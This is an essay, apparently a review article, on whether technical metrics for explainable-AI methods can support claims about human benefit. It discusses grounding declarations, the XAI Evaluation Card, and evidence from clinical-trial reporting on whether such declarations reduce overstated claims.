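Guo and colleagues prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation on top of the application and the prediction. Many XAI methods compute the explanation from those two things alone, so it cannot change the probability of repayment for someone who has already used them perfectly:

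P(repays | application, prediction, explanation) = P(repays | application, prediction)

The best action is therefore the same with or without the explanation. An explanation may still help officers notice something in the application that they would have missed, just as a note that 17 × 23 = 391 saves most people some work, even though a perfect calculator would learn nothing from it. The proof holds whether or not an explanation helps people, so it cannot show which explanations do.

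What does follow for real people is an upper limit. Officers with an explanation cannot on average outperform an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, so

officers' gain ≤ ideal score with the application − officers' score without the explanation

In the example, an explanation could raise the officers' score by at most 0.10, from 0.70 to 0.80. If they already scored 0.80, no explanation could improve their decisions.

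A low theoretic value does not rule out a gain. Suppose 95% of applicants would repay, and the ideal decision-maker scores 0.95 by approving everyone and 0.96 by reading the applications, so the theoretic value is only 0.01. Officers who reject too many people might score 0.80, and an explanation that made them less strict could raise this to 0.94. Guo and colleagues recognise that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value, but treat this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the overall repayment rate could have helped just as much.

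The upper limit also depends on several assumptions:

- The officers know nothing relevant that the ideal decision-maker lacks. An officer who has met the applicant might exceed the limit. To check for such knowledge, Guo and colleagues add people's decisions to the ideal decision-maker's information and see whether its score rises.
- The explanation adds no outside facts about the applicant, such as the result of a new credit check.
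- The score reflects what the bank cares about, and the data resemble the applications that officers will see.
- The researchers have estimated the ideal score correctly. If every text or image in the data is unique, an ideal decision-maker could appear perfect by memorising the answers, so Guo and colleagues group similar cases together. But grouping discards details that people might use.

Guo and colleagues say that participants should see the grouped versions for the limit to hold. But participants in the two published experiments they reanalysed had read the original reviews, so the estimated limits do not strictly apply to those experiments.

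One of those experiments asked people to identify fake hotel reviews. Showing them heat maps raised their accuracy by 0.10, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 0.08. But highlighting random words also raised it by 0.07, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have been unrelated to the content of the explanations, which is why controls like those in the fraud study matter.

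In the other experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted this, because most of the explanations added little information to what people's own decisions already contained. They made the calculation after the results were known, so it does not yet test the framework's predictions. For the book reviews, one kind of explanation did contain additional information that an ideal decision-maker could have benefited from, but accuracy rose by only 0.01, so the participants apparently did not benefit from it.

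The same distinction helps interpret the simulated agents. A model's input and settings determine its output, so an ideal predictor would need no explanation in forward simulation. The agent without explanations reached only 88.7% because it was a limited learner. So how much an explanation helps an agent depends partly on which learner researchers choose. They would still need human data to know whether that learner's limits resemble people's.

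### When developers optimise for a validated proxy

Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers optimise metrics without checking whether these relate to any practical benefit. Even a metric that has passed such a check can become a poor proxy once developers optimise for it, because the check covered only explanations that existed at the time, and optimisation produces new ones.

For example, the bank might find that officers understand the model better when explanations mention three features instead of eight. The shorter explanations may have worked because they left out features that barely affected the decision. If a developer then trains a method to mention as few features as possible, the method will first drop the unimportant ones. After that, it can improve its score only by dropping features that matter. An explanation that mentions only debts would have an excellent score,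 but it would leave out income's effect on the decision.

With a stated range of three to eight features, the bank would know that an explanation with one feature lies outside the evidence. But it could not use the range to detect a method that stays within it by merging debts, income and savings into a single feature called "financial profile". Kazmierczak and colleagues had a similar problem when they selected heat maps by predicted rating alone.

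Optimisation can preserve the link, since a developer may improve the score by making the explanation more useful. Researchers can check whether it has by testing the optimised method with people alongside the one it is meant to replace. If officers improve by about as much as the score predicted, the bank has evidence that the link holds under this kind of optimisation. If only the score improves, the bank should stop using it to choose between such methods.

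## How a declaration of grounding works

Few technical metrics have passed such a test with people, so readers usually need another way to tell whether a score can support a human-centred claim. A grounding declaration, an explicit statement in the paper of the evaluation's grounding level, is meant to provide one. A reader who knows that no people took part can check whether the paper draws conclusions about people anyway.

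### Earlier cards and fact sheets

Doshi-Velez and Kim ended their 2017 paper by asking researchers to describe four things: what the formal definition of the problem leaves out, the level of the evaluation, the relevant features of the task (such as how much time users have), and the relevant features of the explanation (such as whether it uses raw measurements or concepts an expert would recognise). They hoped these descriptions would replace vague claims that a model is interpretable. Only one of their two examples states the level, describing a healthcare agent "evaluated at the level of an application". The other describes sparse linear models "evaluated at global scale". This means that the explanation covers the whole model instead of a single decision, so a reader cannot tell from it whether people took part in the evaluation.

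*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) provides a form for documenting an explanation method in five sections: function, operation, usability, safety and validation. One field describes the intended audience and the background knowledge they need. Another lists the intended applications, so that people do not use the method where it has not been validated. The validation section records user studies and synthetic experiments, which Sokol and Flach match to the three grounding levels. Their example of a proxy is the size of a decision tree, "given an already proven explainability method", which keeps the condition that human experiments should come first.

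Anyone familiar with a method can fill in its fact sheet, even years after the method was published. Sokol and Flach filled one in for LIME and argue that such a list could have prevented some of the problems others had found in LIME, such as unstable explanations. But they already knew about those problems when they filled in the sheet.

*Saliency Cards* (2022) applies a similar idea to heat-map methods, with ten attributes in three groups: how the method works, how it responds to changes in the model or data, and how a person interprets the result.

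*Evaluating Explainability*, published in June 2025 by four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, presents an explainability card for medical devices. (The later journal version notes that it does not represent the agency's policy.) Half of the card describes the audience, the task, the model and how the developers validated the explanations. The other half reports four criteria: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Developers can compute the first three from existing data, but need medical professionals to assess usefulness, so a reader can see which results came from people and which from formulas. The researchers did not assess usefulness in their case study, which used 150 synthetic mammograms.

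They recommend testing the criteria in order and involving medical experts only once a method has passed the first three. This saves the experts' time, but it means a method must pass the plausibility test before they see it. In the earlier watermark example, the faithful heat map would fail that test and the misleading one would pass. The researchers describe a similar case, in which an explanation correctly shows that a model relies on patient information in the image background. They set no pass mark for any criterion, so developers could still let such an explanation through.

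### The surveys behind the XAI Evaluation Card

Gipiškis and Kurasova designed their card after reviewing eleven surveys of XAI evaluation published between 2021 and 2025. They found five recurring problems. Researchers introduce metrics without saying which properties the metrics target, and report results without stating the context in which those results are valid. Few test how sensitive or stable a metric is when they first propose it. Researchers also rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics, and they are inconsistent about providing code.

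One of the surveys, by Pawlicki and others, identified close to a hundred metrics and found papers that used the same name for different calculations. Another, by Coroama and Groza, checked whether papers came with an implementation and found that many metrics existed only as definitions. Gipiškis and Kurasova do not count how many of the surveys report each problem, so it is unclear whether the five problems are equally common.

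Gipiškis and Kurasova say that the literature lacks declarations of grounding level, and separately that it relies too heavily on functionally grounded evaluation, but they don't list the missing declarations as one of their five problems. On their conference poster, they match the parts of the card to these problems, and the part that contains the grounding level corresponds only to the failure to name target properties. Their evidence for the reliance on functionally grounded evaluation is mixed. The poster cites a survey by Mohseni and others, but according to their paper, that survey found that most evaluations measured how well people perform with AI, which would require human participants. The counts by Nauta and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues are better evidence that researchers seldom test explanations with people.

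### The card's four parts

The card has 12 fields, which the authors of a new metric complete as a table or appendix to their paper.

| Part | Field | What authors provide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Metric name | A unique, descriptive name |
| | Target properties | Every property the metric is meant to measure, with references to definitions |
| | Grounding level | One or more of the three levels |
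| Scope and context | Evaluation context | The type of model and data, and whether explanations cover one output or the whole model |
| | Assumptions | Everything the metric takes for granted, such as independent features |
| Implementation and validation | Implementation | Whether code is available, and where |
| | Validation evidence | Tests of sensitivity and stability, correlation with related metrics, and computing cost |
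| | Gaming risk | How a method could get a high score without improving the target property |
| | Known failure cases | Conditions in which the metric misleads |
| Relationships and limitations | Relationship to other metrics | Metrics for the same property, and whether they agree |
| | Disagreement handling | Which property takes priority in the intended use if metrics conflict, and why |
| | Limitations | The metric's main weaknesses, and where nobody should use it |

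Authors may mark a field as not applicable if they give a reason. They may also use any grounding level, since the card is meant to make their choice visible without requiring them to run user studies.

Gipiškis and Kurasova define the levels slightly differently from Doshi-Velez and Kim. They describe human-grounded evaluation as user studies, and application-grounded evaluation as studies with domain experts in deployment settings. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count experts doing a partial version of the real task as application-grounded. The radiologists in the lung cancer study would meet that definition, but they might not meet the card's if they read the scans for research rather than patient care. Authors who fill in the card should therefore name the level and say what participants did.

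### A completed card for the deletion score

Gipiškis and Kurasova illustrate the template with a card for the deletion score. They correctly list faithfulness as the target property and functionally-grounded as the level. A reader of these two fields would know that a good score is meant to show something about the model and that nobody tested it on people.

The card also warns of the score's main technical weaknesses, such as its dependence on the replacement value, and advises against using the score alone.

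Other fields are less complete. The validation field mentions "empirical studies" without naming any, and gives no results on stability or correlation with other metrics, although the template calls for both. The list of assumptions omits the assumption that features are independent, which is the template's first example, even though the card later warns that correlated features can make the score misleading.

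Two fields of the card appear to reverse the direction of the score. The warning about gaming describes the result as a "high" score, although a collapse in confidence makes the area small. The field for known failure cases states that a redundant feature can make the score "artificially low despite a good explanation", but a redundant feature keeps the area large, as in the mortgage example, so the score is high.

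*RISE*, the card's source for the metric, treats lower scores as better. Its results for one image classifier show what would happen if a reader assumed the opposite.

| Method | Deletion score | Rank if lower is better | Rank if higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 1 | 4 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 2 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 3 | 2 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 4 | 1 |

Both fields would be correct for a reversed score, such as one minus the area. But the card lists the metric as "area under the curve" and links to the original code, with no mention of a reversal. The template may have contributed to the mistake, because the prompt in its gaming-risk field is about how a method could achieve a "high score", which implies that high is good. A field for whether higher or lower scores are better would help.

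The mistake does not affect the declared grounding level, but it shows that a completed card can contain errors even when the template's designers filled it in. Reviewers should therefore check cards against the original sources.

### Checking an abstract against its evidence

The following abstract is invented, as are all the results that follow. SHAP is a widely used feature attribution method.

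> ClearLoan explains a bank's credit model by ranking the features behind each decision. On 5,000 applications, its mean deletion score is 0.31, against 0.38 for SHAP. ClearLoan helps loan officers understand the model better and catch wrongful rejections.

To check it, a reader starts by identifying the claims. The phrase "the features behind each decision" in the first sentence implies that the ranking is faithful, a claim that is easy to miss. The second sentence reports a computed result. The third makes two human-centred claims, that officers understand the model better and that they catch more wrongful rejections.

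The next step is to identify the grounding level. This evaluation is functionally grounded because nobody saw an explanation during it. The evidence supports the claimed difference in scores. It also gives some support to the claim of greater faithfulness, depending on how the researchers replaced the deleted features. It does not support either claim about loan officers unless earlier studies have shown that deletion scores predict what officers understand or how many wrongful rejections they catch.

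The researchers can then narrow the claim:

> ClearLoan ranks features by their estimated importance to a bank's credit model. We tested it on 5,000 applications, replacing deleted features with average values. Its mean deletion score was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for SHAP, which suggests that its rankings are more faithful to the model than SHAP's. We have not tested whether the rankings help loan officers.

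They could still say that they designed ClearLoan for loan officers, because that describes their purpose and not a result.

If the researchers want to keep the claim about wrongful rejections, they need a study with loan officers. A bank does not normally learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the researchers could use old loans whose outcome is known and select 40 that the model would have rejected. Suppose 10 of these borrowers repaid and 30 did not. Three groups of officers review all 40 cases with the model's prediction, and two of the groups also see an explanation.

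| Information shown | Wrongful rejections overturned (of 10) | Correct rejections overturned (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 4.0 | 3.0 | 31.0 |
| Prediction and SHAP | 5.0 | 4.0 | 31.0 |
| Prediction and ClearLoan | 6.5 | 9.0 | 27.5 |

Even if these differences were too large to be due to chance, the original sentence would be misleading. Officers using ClearLoan caught more wrongful rejections than officers who saw only the prediction, but they also overturned three times as many correct rejections and made fewer correct decisions overall. The researchers would have to report both effects. They would still lack evidence that officers understood the model better, which they could test by asking officers to predict its outputs.

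The table below applies the same comparison to each grounding level.

| Grounding level | Example of a permitted claim | Example of a claim not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally-grounded | ClearLoan has a better deletion score than SHAP on this model | ClearLoan helps people understand the model |
| Human-grounded | Online participants predicted this model's outputs more accurately with ClearLoan | ClearLoan helps loan officers make better decisions |
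| Application-grounded | Officers at this bank made more correct decisions with ClearLoan | ClearLoan improves decisions at other banks or in medicine |

Each claim is permitted only if the researchers ran the study well and found the result claimed. A validated proxy is an exception to the first row, within the limits of its validation. The second row is somewhat stricter than Doshi-Velez and Kim, who accept a human experiment on a closely related task as evidence for work on a particular application. Such an experiment can be good evidence, but the claim should still name the task participants did.

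### What the card leaves out

The card is meant for studies that propose a metric, but overreach is also common in papers that only use one. Sebukpor and colleagues used an existing metric, intersection over union, to support a claim about clinicians' trust, so they would not have had to complete a card. Even if a metric's inventors correctly declare it functionally-grounded, thousands of later papers can still use it to make claims about people. Other researchers can write cards for existing metrics, as Gipiškis and Kurasova did for the deletion score, but those cards would not appear in the papers that make the claims.

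The card also has no field for the claim itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule compares a claim with an evaluation, but the card records only the evaluation. The ClearLoan paper could declare its deletion score functionally-grounded in an appendix without changing its abstract. Even the target property can suggest a human benefit, since "clarity" is one of the template's examples. If a metric had clarity as its target and a functionally-grounded label, a reader would have to work out that nobody had checked whether the explanations were clear to anyone.

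The card also doesn't name the intended users. The disagreement field mentions the deployment scenario, but authors can describe a scenario such as a safety audit without saying who will read the explanation or what those readers know. The 2019 fact sheets and the 2025 medical card both name the audience. They describe explanation methods, which have more obvious users than metrics do, but a metric's description also has to include people if researchers want to use the metric as evidence about them.

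The validation field has a similar gap, because it covers correlation with related metrics but not with anything people do. A new measure of sparsity could be stable, sensitive and almost perfectly correlated with older measures of sparsity, and its inventors could fill in the field without knowing whether sparser explanations help anyone. Correlation between two metrics may only show that they measure the same thing. For human-centred claims, the field should also record which human outcome the metric predicted, for which users and in which task, or state that nobody has tested this.

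To reduce the work, Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that a language model could draft the factual fields, including the grounding level. Drafting the level would be easy for the deletion score but harder for a score trained on human ratings or for a language model that plays the user, because papers describe such evaluations as human-centred even when nobody responded to the explanations being scored. A language model that copied the paper's wording could put the wrong level on the card, so the authors should choose the level themselves.

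### A one-sentence declaration

One sentence in the abstract could close most of these gaps. The wording below is a new suggestion, not taken from any of the published cards.

> We claim [effect] for [intended users and task]. Our evidence is [grounding level], from [the score, or the participants, what they did and the comparison]. The evidence linking this result to any broader human benefit we claim is [study, or "none"].

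Any paper that evaluates an explanation could include this sentence, whether or not it proposes a metric. If the claim is only about the model, the authors can say so in place of naming an effect on users, but they should still name the people the explanation is for. For the narrowed ClearLoan abstract, the sentence might be:

> We claim that ClearLoan, which we designed for loan officers, is more faithful than SHAP to one credit model. Our evidence is functionally-grounded and consists of deletion scores on 5,000 applications. We have no evidence that these scores predict what officers understand or decide.

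Sebukpor and colleagues would have had to put their cancer study's claim that explanations enhance clinical trust next to a mean overlap of 0.08 and the word "none". A reader could see the mismatch without searching the methods section. A paper that makes several claims may need several such sentences, since one study can support a claim about faithfulness and leave a claim about trust untested.

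Authors can declare the wrong level of grounding. Asking them to describe the participants, their task and the comparison at least gives readers the information to check it.

### A recent paper that states its level

In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) describe their evaluation as "closest to the application-grounded category". XALIGN is a visual tool that shows rules extracted from a model beside feature attributions from three methods, so that users can see where the explanations disagree. The researchers tested it on a model that classifies weather events by whether ice in clouds appears in a weather model's output, in observations or in both.

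Three specialists each gave one interview, thinking aloud as they used the tool. They answered questions about how to read the display and what they could learn from it, then rated statements about it. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction and that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much. One agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure.

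Kathirgamanathan and colleagues justify the label by saying that domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset. Only one of the three experts specialised in meteorological data, and the other two specialised in visualisation. The dataset was real but the task was not, because the participants answered the researchers' questions instead of using the tool to check a model for their own work.

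The best argument for the application-grounded label is that XALIGN is also meant for XAI specialists who audit models, and the visualisation experts represented that group. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also accept part of an audit as the task, but they expect an application-grounded evaluation to measure the result of the work. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues collected opinions about the tool and had no comparison condition, so human-grounded is the more accurate label.

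Their claims are mostly more modest than the label. The abstract reports that participants "found XALIGN useful", and the paper calls the study preliminary and acknowledges that it had few participants, only one of them familiar with the weather data. It goes further when it treats the participants' agreement about over-trust as support for one of the tool's core aims, because the researchers did not test whether anyone became less likely to accept a wrong prediction. A declaration that fits the study would be:

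> We claim that three specialists, one of them in meteorological data, found XALIGN useful for identifying influential features. Our evidence is human-grounded and comes from one interview with each specialist, with no comparison condition. We have no evidence that these opinions predict better judgements about when to trust the model.

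## Whether declaring the grounding reduces overreach

Gipiškis and Kurasova claim that grounding declarations "prevent" overreach, but they report no experiment that tests this. As of October 2026, no one else appears to have published a test either, and I found no sign that any journal or conference has adopted the card since they presented it at a workshop on XAI for computer vision.

Their claim is plausible, but it depends on four premises that they do not spell out:

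1. Authors label the grounding level correctly.
2. The label makes a mismatch between the evidence and the claim visible.
3. Authors, reviewers or readers notice the mismatch.
4. One of them then changes the claim or gives it less weight.

A declaration reduces overreach only in papers where all four premises hold. Suppose that 100 papers overreach, and that each premise holds in 80% of the papers where the previous one held. Authors would label 80 papers correctly, the mismatch would be visible in 64, someone would notice it in about 51, and someone would act on it in about 41. The other 59 or so would mislead people as before. Declarations could therefore be well worth having even if most overreach continued.

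Most of the evidence on these premises comes from other fields: AI model documentation, benchmark reporting, and clinical trials. It shows how similar rules have worked for different authors and readers, so it can only suggest what would happen in XAI.

### Whether authors choose the right label

Authors may declare the wrong grounding because even experts describe some evaluations ambiguously. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar where XAI researchers defined criteria for evaluating explanations and named a source for each. They listed "Human" as the source for a user's understanding and "Model (may require human-verified ground truth)" as the source for fidelity. An author who compares heat maps with doctors' outlines could conclude from the fidelity entry that the evaluation is partly human-grounded.

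A clear rule would remove much of this ambiguity. Suh and colleagues faced the same question when they sorted papers for their survey, and they decided that neither a comparison with human annotations nor training a model or XAI method on human data alone counted as human validation. Three people scored each paper and settled disagreements together, so informed readers can apply such a rule, although the survey does not report how often they disagreed at first.

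The line between human-grounded and application-grounded evaluation is harder to draw, as the XALIGN study showed. But the most basic overreach is making a claim about people based on a formula, and authors only have to say whether anyone responded to the explanations to expose it. Reviewers can check the answer in the methods section. The first premise is therefore most secure for papers with no participants, which are also the papers that most need the label.

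### Whether the label exposes the mismatch

A paper can label its grounding correctly and still overreach in its abstract, and readers may not notice the mismatch. The card goes in a table or an appendix, while many people read only the abstract. The label is also jargon: "functionally-grounded" sounds like praise, and a newcomer could easily miss that it means no people took part. Authors can address both problems by declaring the grounding in plain words in the abstract, next to the claim.

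Medical researchers have recently adopted a rule of this kind. Clinical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome that matters to patients, such as stroke, because this takes less time and fewer participants. Technical metrics that stand in for human understanding play a similar role. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) extends CONSORT, a 25-item checklist for reporting randomised trials. Under the extension, researchers should state in the abstract that the main outcome is a surrogate and name the outcome it replaces. They should also report whether anyone has validated the surrogate in a similar setting, and interpret their results accordingly. If the invented ClearLoan paper followed these rules, its abstract would have to present the deletion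 score as a substitute for what loan officers understand or decide.

A reader who knows that an outcome is a surrogate does not necessarily know how good a surrogate it is. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which the correlation between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival was 0.7 or less for 52% of the surrogates and at least 0.85 for only 23%. They also cite an analysis of trials published in 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of the 109 reports that used a surrogate as the main outcome discussed its validity. A label that only names an evaluation's grounding also omits how good that grounding is, which the last part of the one-sentence declaration is meant to supply.

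These figures describe the problem the extension addresses, but cannot show whether the extension works. The published pilot tested whether eight trial investigators found the new items clear, not whether the items change what readers conclude. Medicine also has an advantage over XAI because trials can often check a surrogate against an agreed outcome such as death, while XAI researchers do not agree on a single measure of understanding.

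### Whether readers and reviewers notice

The experiment that comes closest to testing declarations found no effect on readers. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) took 30 abstracts that favoured a medical treatment and made two versions of each, one with a limitations section just before the conclusion and one without. The section was at most two sentences long, typically 27 words. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each and rate their confidence in the results from 0 to 10.

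The average was 4.6 without the limitations and 4.4 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from −0.4 to 0.7, which excludes the one-point drop the trial was designed to detect but not a small effect. If grounding declarations worked the same way, a correct and visible caveat would leave most readers about as confident as before.

Grounding declarations might not work in the same way as limitations sections, for several reasons. Only two of the 30 limitations sections concerned indirect evidence, where a study measures something other than the outcome of interest. Those two are the nearest equivalent to a grounding declaration. Most of the others warned about biased studies, small samples or missing publications. The clinicians were also unusually expert (59% had training in clinical epidemiology), and their confidence was already low, so they may have suspected such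 problems without being told. Yavchitz and colleagues also asked how confident readers were in the results and conclusions, not whether the conclusions went beyond the evidence.

Changing the claim itself may have more effect than adding a caveat. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians read abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant. The half who read versions with spin, meaning wording that makes a neutral or negative result seem favourable, rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a 10-point scale than those who read versions without it (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Together with the limitations trial, this suggests that a declaration will help most if it leads authors to rewrite the sentence that overreaches. The two trials don't prove that rewording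 works better than a caveat, because their confidence intervals overlap and they used different abstracts and questions.

Peer reviewers can miss a mismatch even though they see the whole paper before publication and should be better placed than readers to spot one. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which peer reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the papers examined, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add spin. Those reviewers had no declaration to help them, so the 80% figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how well a declaration would work.

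An author who has to write "none" after "evidence linking this result to any broader human benefit" might notice the mismatch with the abstract and soften it before anyone else reads it. However, Suh and colleagues found that many papers without a human evaluation treated their explanations as "intuitively obvious", for example because they were short or written in ordinary language. An author who believes this will see no mismatch to correct.

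The same survey also gives a reason for caution. Eleven of the papers cited Miller and colleagues' 2017 criticism of the lack of behavioural experiments, but five of those 11 did no human evaluation. The other six did, a rate of 55%, which is almost the same as the 54% among all the papers that Suh and colleagues scored. Knowing about the criticism was therefore not enough to ensure a human test. The sample is too small to show that knowing about it made no difference, since six out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%. Citing an article is also a much weaker prompt than stating the grounding of one's own evidence, and some of the five papers may have made no claim that required participants.

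### Whether anyone changes the claim

People can notice a problem with a study and still accept its claim. In the spin experiment, clinicians who read the abstracts with spin rated the trials as less rigorous on average, but also rated the treatments as more beneficial. Readers of an XAI paper could similarly notice that an evaluation had no participants and still conclude that the explanations help doctors.

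Clinical trials also show that overstated claims can remain common after a field adopts reporting rules. Manyara and colleagues say that CONSORT has made trial reports more complete. But *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in the conclusions of 45 of 93 abstracts (48%), all from trials whose main outcome was not significant. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) from similar trials in allergy and immunology. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* notes that many abstracts still fall short of the CONSORT standard despite efforts to improve reporting.

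None of these counts compares papers that followed the rules with papers that did not, so spin might have been even more common without CONSORT. The diabetic neuropathy paper also argues that current guidelines do not address spin directly. A requirement to report sample size cannot be expected to change how authors word their conclusions. The XAI Evaluation Card has a similar weakness because it has no field for the claim.

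Asking for a change in wording does not always work either. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial by Ghannad and others (2021), in which an editorial intervention aimed specifically at spin in abstract conclusions had no significant effect.

The best counterexample comes from a US research funder, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which must peer-review every final report before publishing it. Its reviewers and editors check for spin during the review. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* found that they identified spin in 55 of 64 reports, and that authors addressed the comments in 47 of those 55. In 15 reports, reviewers objected to inappropriate extrapolation, the type of spin closest to overreach.

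Unlike a declaration, PCORI's process has reviewers tell authors which sentence is wrong and requires the authors to respond to their funder. The study had no comparison group and counted only the spin that reviewers caught. Still, it shows that authors often revise overstated claims when a reviewer points them out. A grounding declaration might make such claims easier to find, but a reviewer would still have to object.

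### Added work, empty fields and enforcement

Even an effective declaration cannot help in papers that omit it. Gipiškis and Kurasova recognise that their card could fail for lack of adoption and propose three remedies. Conferences could add the card to the reproducibility checklists that authors already complete. Templates in common formats, including a machine-readable one, would make cards quicker to write and easier to search. Workshops could try the card first, since they bring specialists together and give quick feedback, and larger venues could follow once it proved useful.

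Model cards are an example of voluntary adoption. A model card is a short document that describes an AI model, its training, its uses and its limits, and it is one of the formats the XAI card is based on. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

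| Section | All model cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Model cards usually described how a model had been built but rarely discussed its weaknesses. Popular models had better cards, yet most of those still lacked a limitations section. More recently, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered technical matters such as architecture, while over 80% had nothing on interpretability.

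These figures probably understate what a conference could achieve. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, including hobbyists with no reason to write a careful model card, but a conference can reject papers with missing fields. Declaring a grounding level is also easier than writing a limitations section, because authors only have to choose from three options.

The added work is a fairly weak objection. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards of about 600 words for 42 models, and each took 40 minutes on average. The full XAI card, with 12 fields, might take longer because authors would have to look for failure cases and compare their metric with others. A declaration of two or three sentences should take a few minutes. It would take longer if authors discovered that they had no evidence for their main claim, but that time would be well spent.

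Automation could reduce the work further but might also encourage box-ticking. Of the 639 model cards with an environmental impact section, 542 had one that appeared to be standard text generated by model-building software. Hardly any cards would have had the section without such tools, but the tools also let authors publish it without thinking about it. This may not matter much for a grounding level, because a correctly ticked box is informative however little thought went into it. Stock phrases would do more harm in the part of a declaration that links the score to a human benefit. If every paper included the sentence "future work will include user studies", readers would soon skip it, so authors should have to name a study or write "none".

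Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to avoid unfilled forms by assembling cards automatically from existing records. They argue that forms completed by hand duplicate work and have not been widely adopted. Their project has a similar name to the XAI card but concerns benchmark results for AI models. Across 635 benchmarks, the median card was only 10.7% complete. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

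Nobody had asked the benchmarks' creators to supply these fields, so the first figure does not measure how often people ignore a form. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record of the type that describes a benchmark's design and limits, so the rest were bound to have large gaps. The 180 cases in which both a model's developer and an outside party had reported results are more relevant. The developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outside reports contained an average of 16.6%. This difference may exist only because outside evaluators use software that records settings automatically. But if people also document their own work less fully in XAI, reviewers should not rely on authors to volunteer a declaration.

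Enforcement is therefore the weakest part of the proposal. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe reviewer checklists as "soft enforcement" and think making cards mandatory at the review stage would probably be the strongest form. Under their plan, reviewers would check whether a paper includes a card and whether its key fields are detailed enough. An overreaching paper could pass both checks, so reviewers should also check whether every human-centred claim matches the declared level or cites a study showing that the score predicts the claimed benefit.

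Adding that question would not conflict with their decision to let authors choose the grounding level, because a conference can accept any level of evidence and still insist that authors' claims match it. They left the choice to authors because XAI evaluations vary so much. Another reason to do so is that if a conference required human studies, some authors would run hasty ones, and others would describe a computation as human-grounded. Authors have more reason to be honest when "functionally-grounded" is an acceptable answer. Manyara and colleagues take the same approach to surrogate endpoints, asking for transparency without requiring any change to a trial's design.

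### When a label looks like a mark of quality

Readers can easily mistake the three levels for a ranking, with application-grounded evaluation as the best. They could trust a careless study with three doctors more than a careful computation, even if the computation fully supported the paper's claim about faithfulness. The label "human-grounded" also covers studies of very different quality. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with human evaluations, and 13 of them did not report how many people took part.

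The mere presence of a declaration might also make a paper look more trustworthy. In the trial of limitations sections, clinicians rated the reviews as slightly more rigorous when the abstract included a limitations section, by 0.4 points out of 10, assuming the paper calculates this difference in the same direction as the one for confidence. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.0), so it may be due to chance. But an increase of that size would still matter if it made readers more willing to believe a claim that the declaration should have made them doubt.

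To reduce this risk, authors can use the full one-sentence declaration instead of the label alone, and venues can avoid turning levels into scores or badges. Reuel and colleagues took the second approach with their benchmark cards, which list missing information but assign no grades or pass marks.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could adapt the trial by Yavchitz and colleagues to test grounding declarations directly. They could take 40 abstracts of XAI papers and remove the author and method names. In 20 of them, the authors would base a human-centred claim on a technical metric alone. In the other 20, the evidence would support the claim, either because the authors had tested it with people or because they claimed only faithfulness. Researchers would need the supported claims to find out whether a declaration helps reviewers tell good claims from bad or just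 makes them suspicious of every claim.

Each abstract would have three versions: one without a declaration, one with only the technical label, and one with a plain statement such as "No people took part in this evaluation, and we know of no evidence that the score predicts what doctors understand." Comparing the last two would show whether jargon weakens the declaration. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes two randomised trials that made a similar comparison, using summaries of a health study that expressed uncertainty in standard technical terms, in plain language or not at all.

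The researchers would randomly assign each participant, a reviewer for XAI conferences, one version of one abstract without revealing the study's purpose. For the main question, participants would rate from 0 to 10 how well the reported evidence supports the human-centred claim (or the claim of faithfulness, where that is the only one). This question should appear among others about novelty and clarity so that it does not alert reviewers to the problem. Participants would also say whether they would request a change to the claim.

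The number of reviewers needed in each group depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

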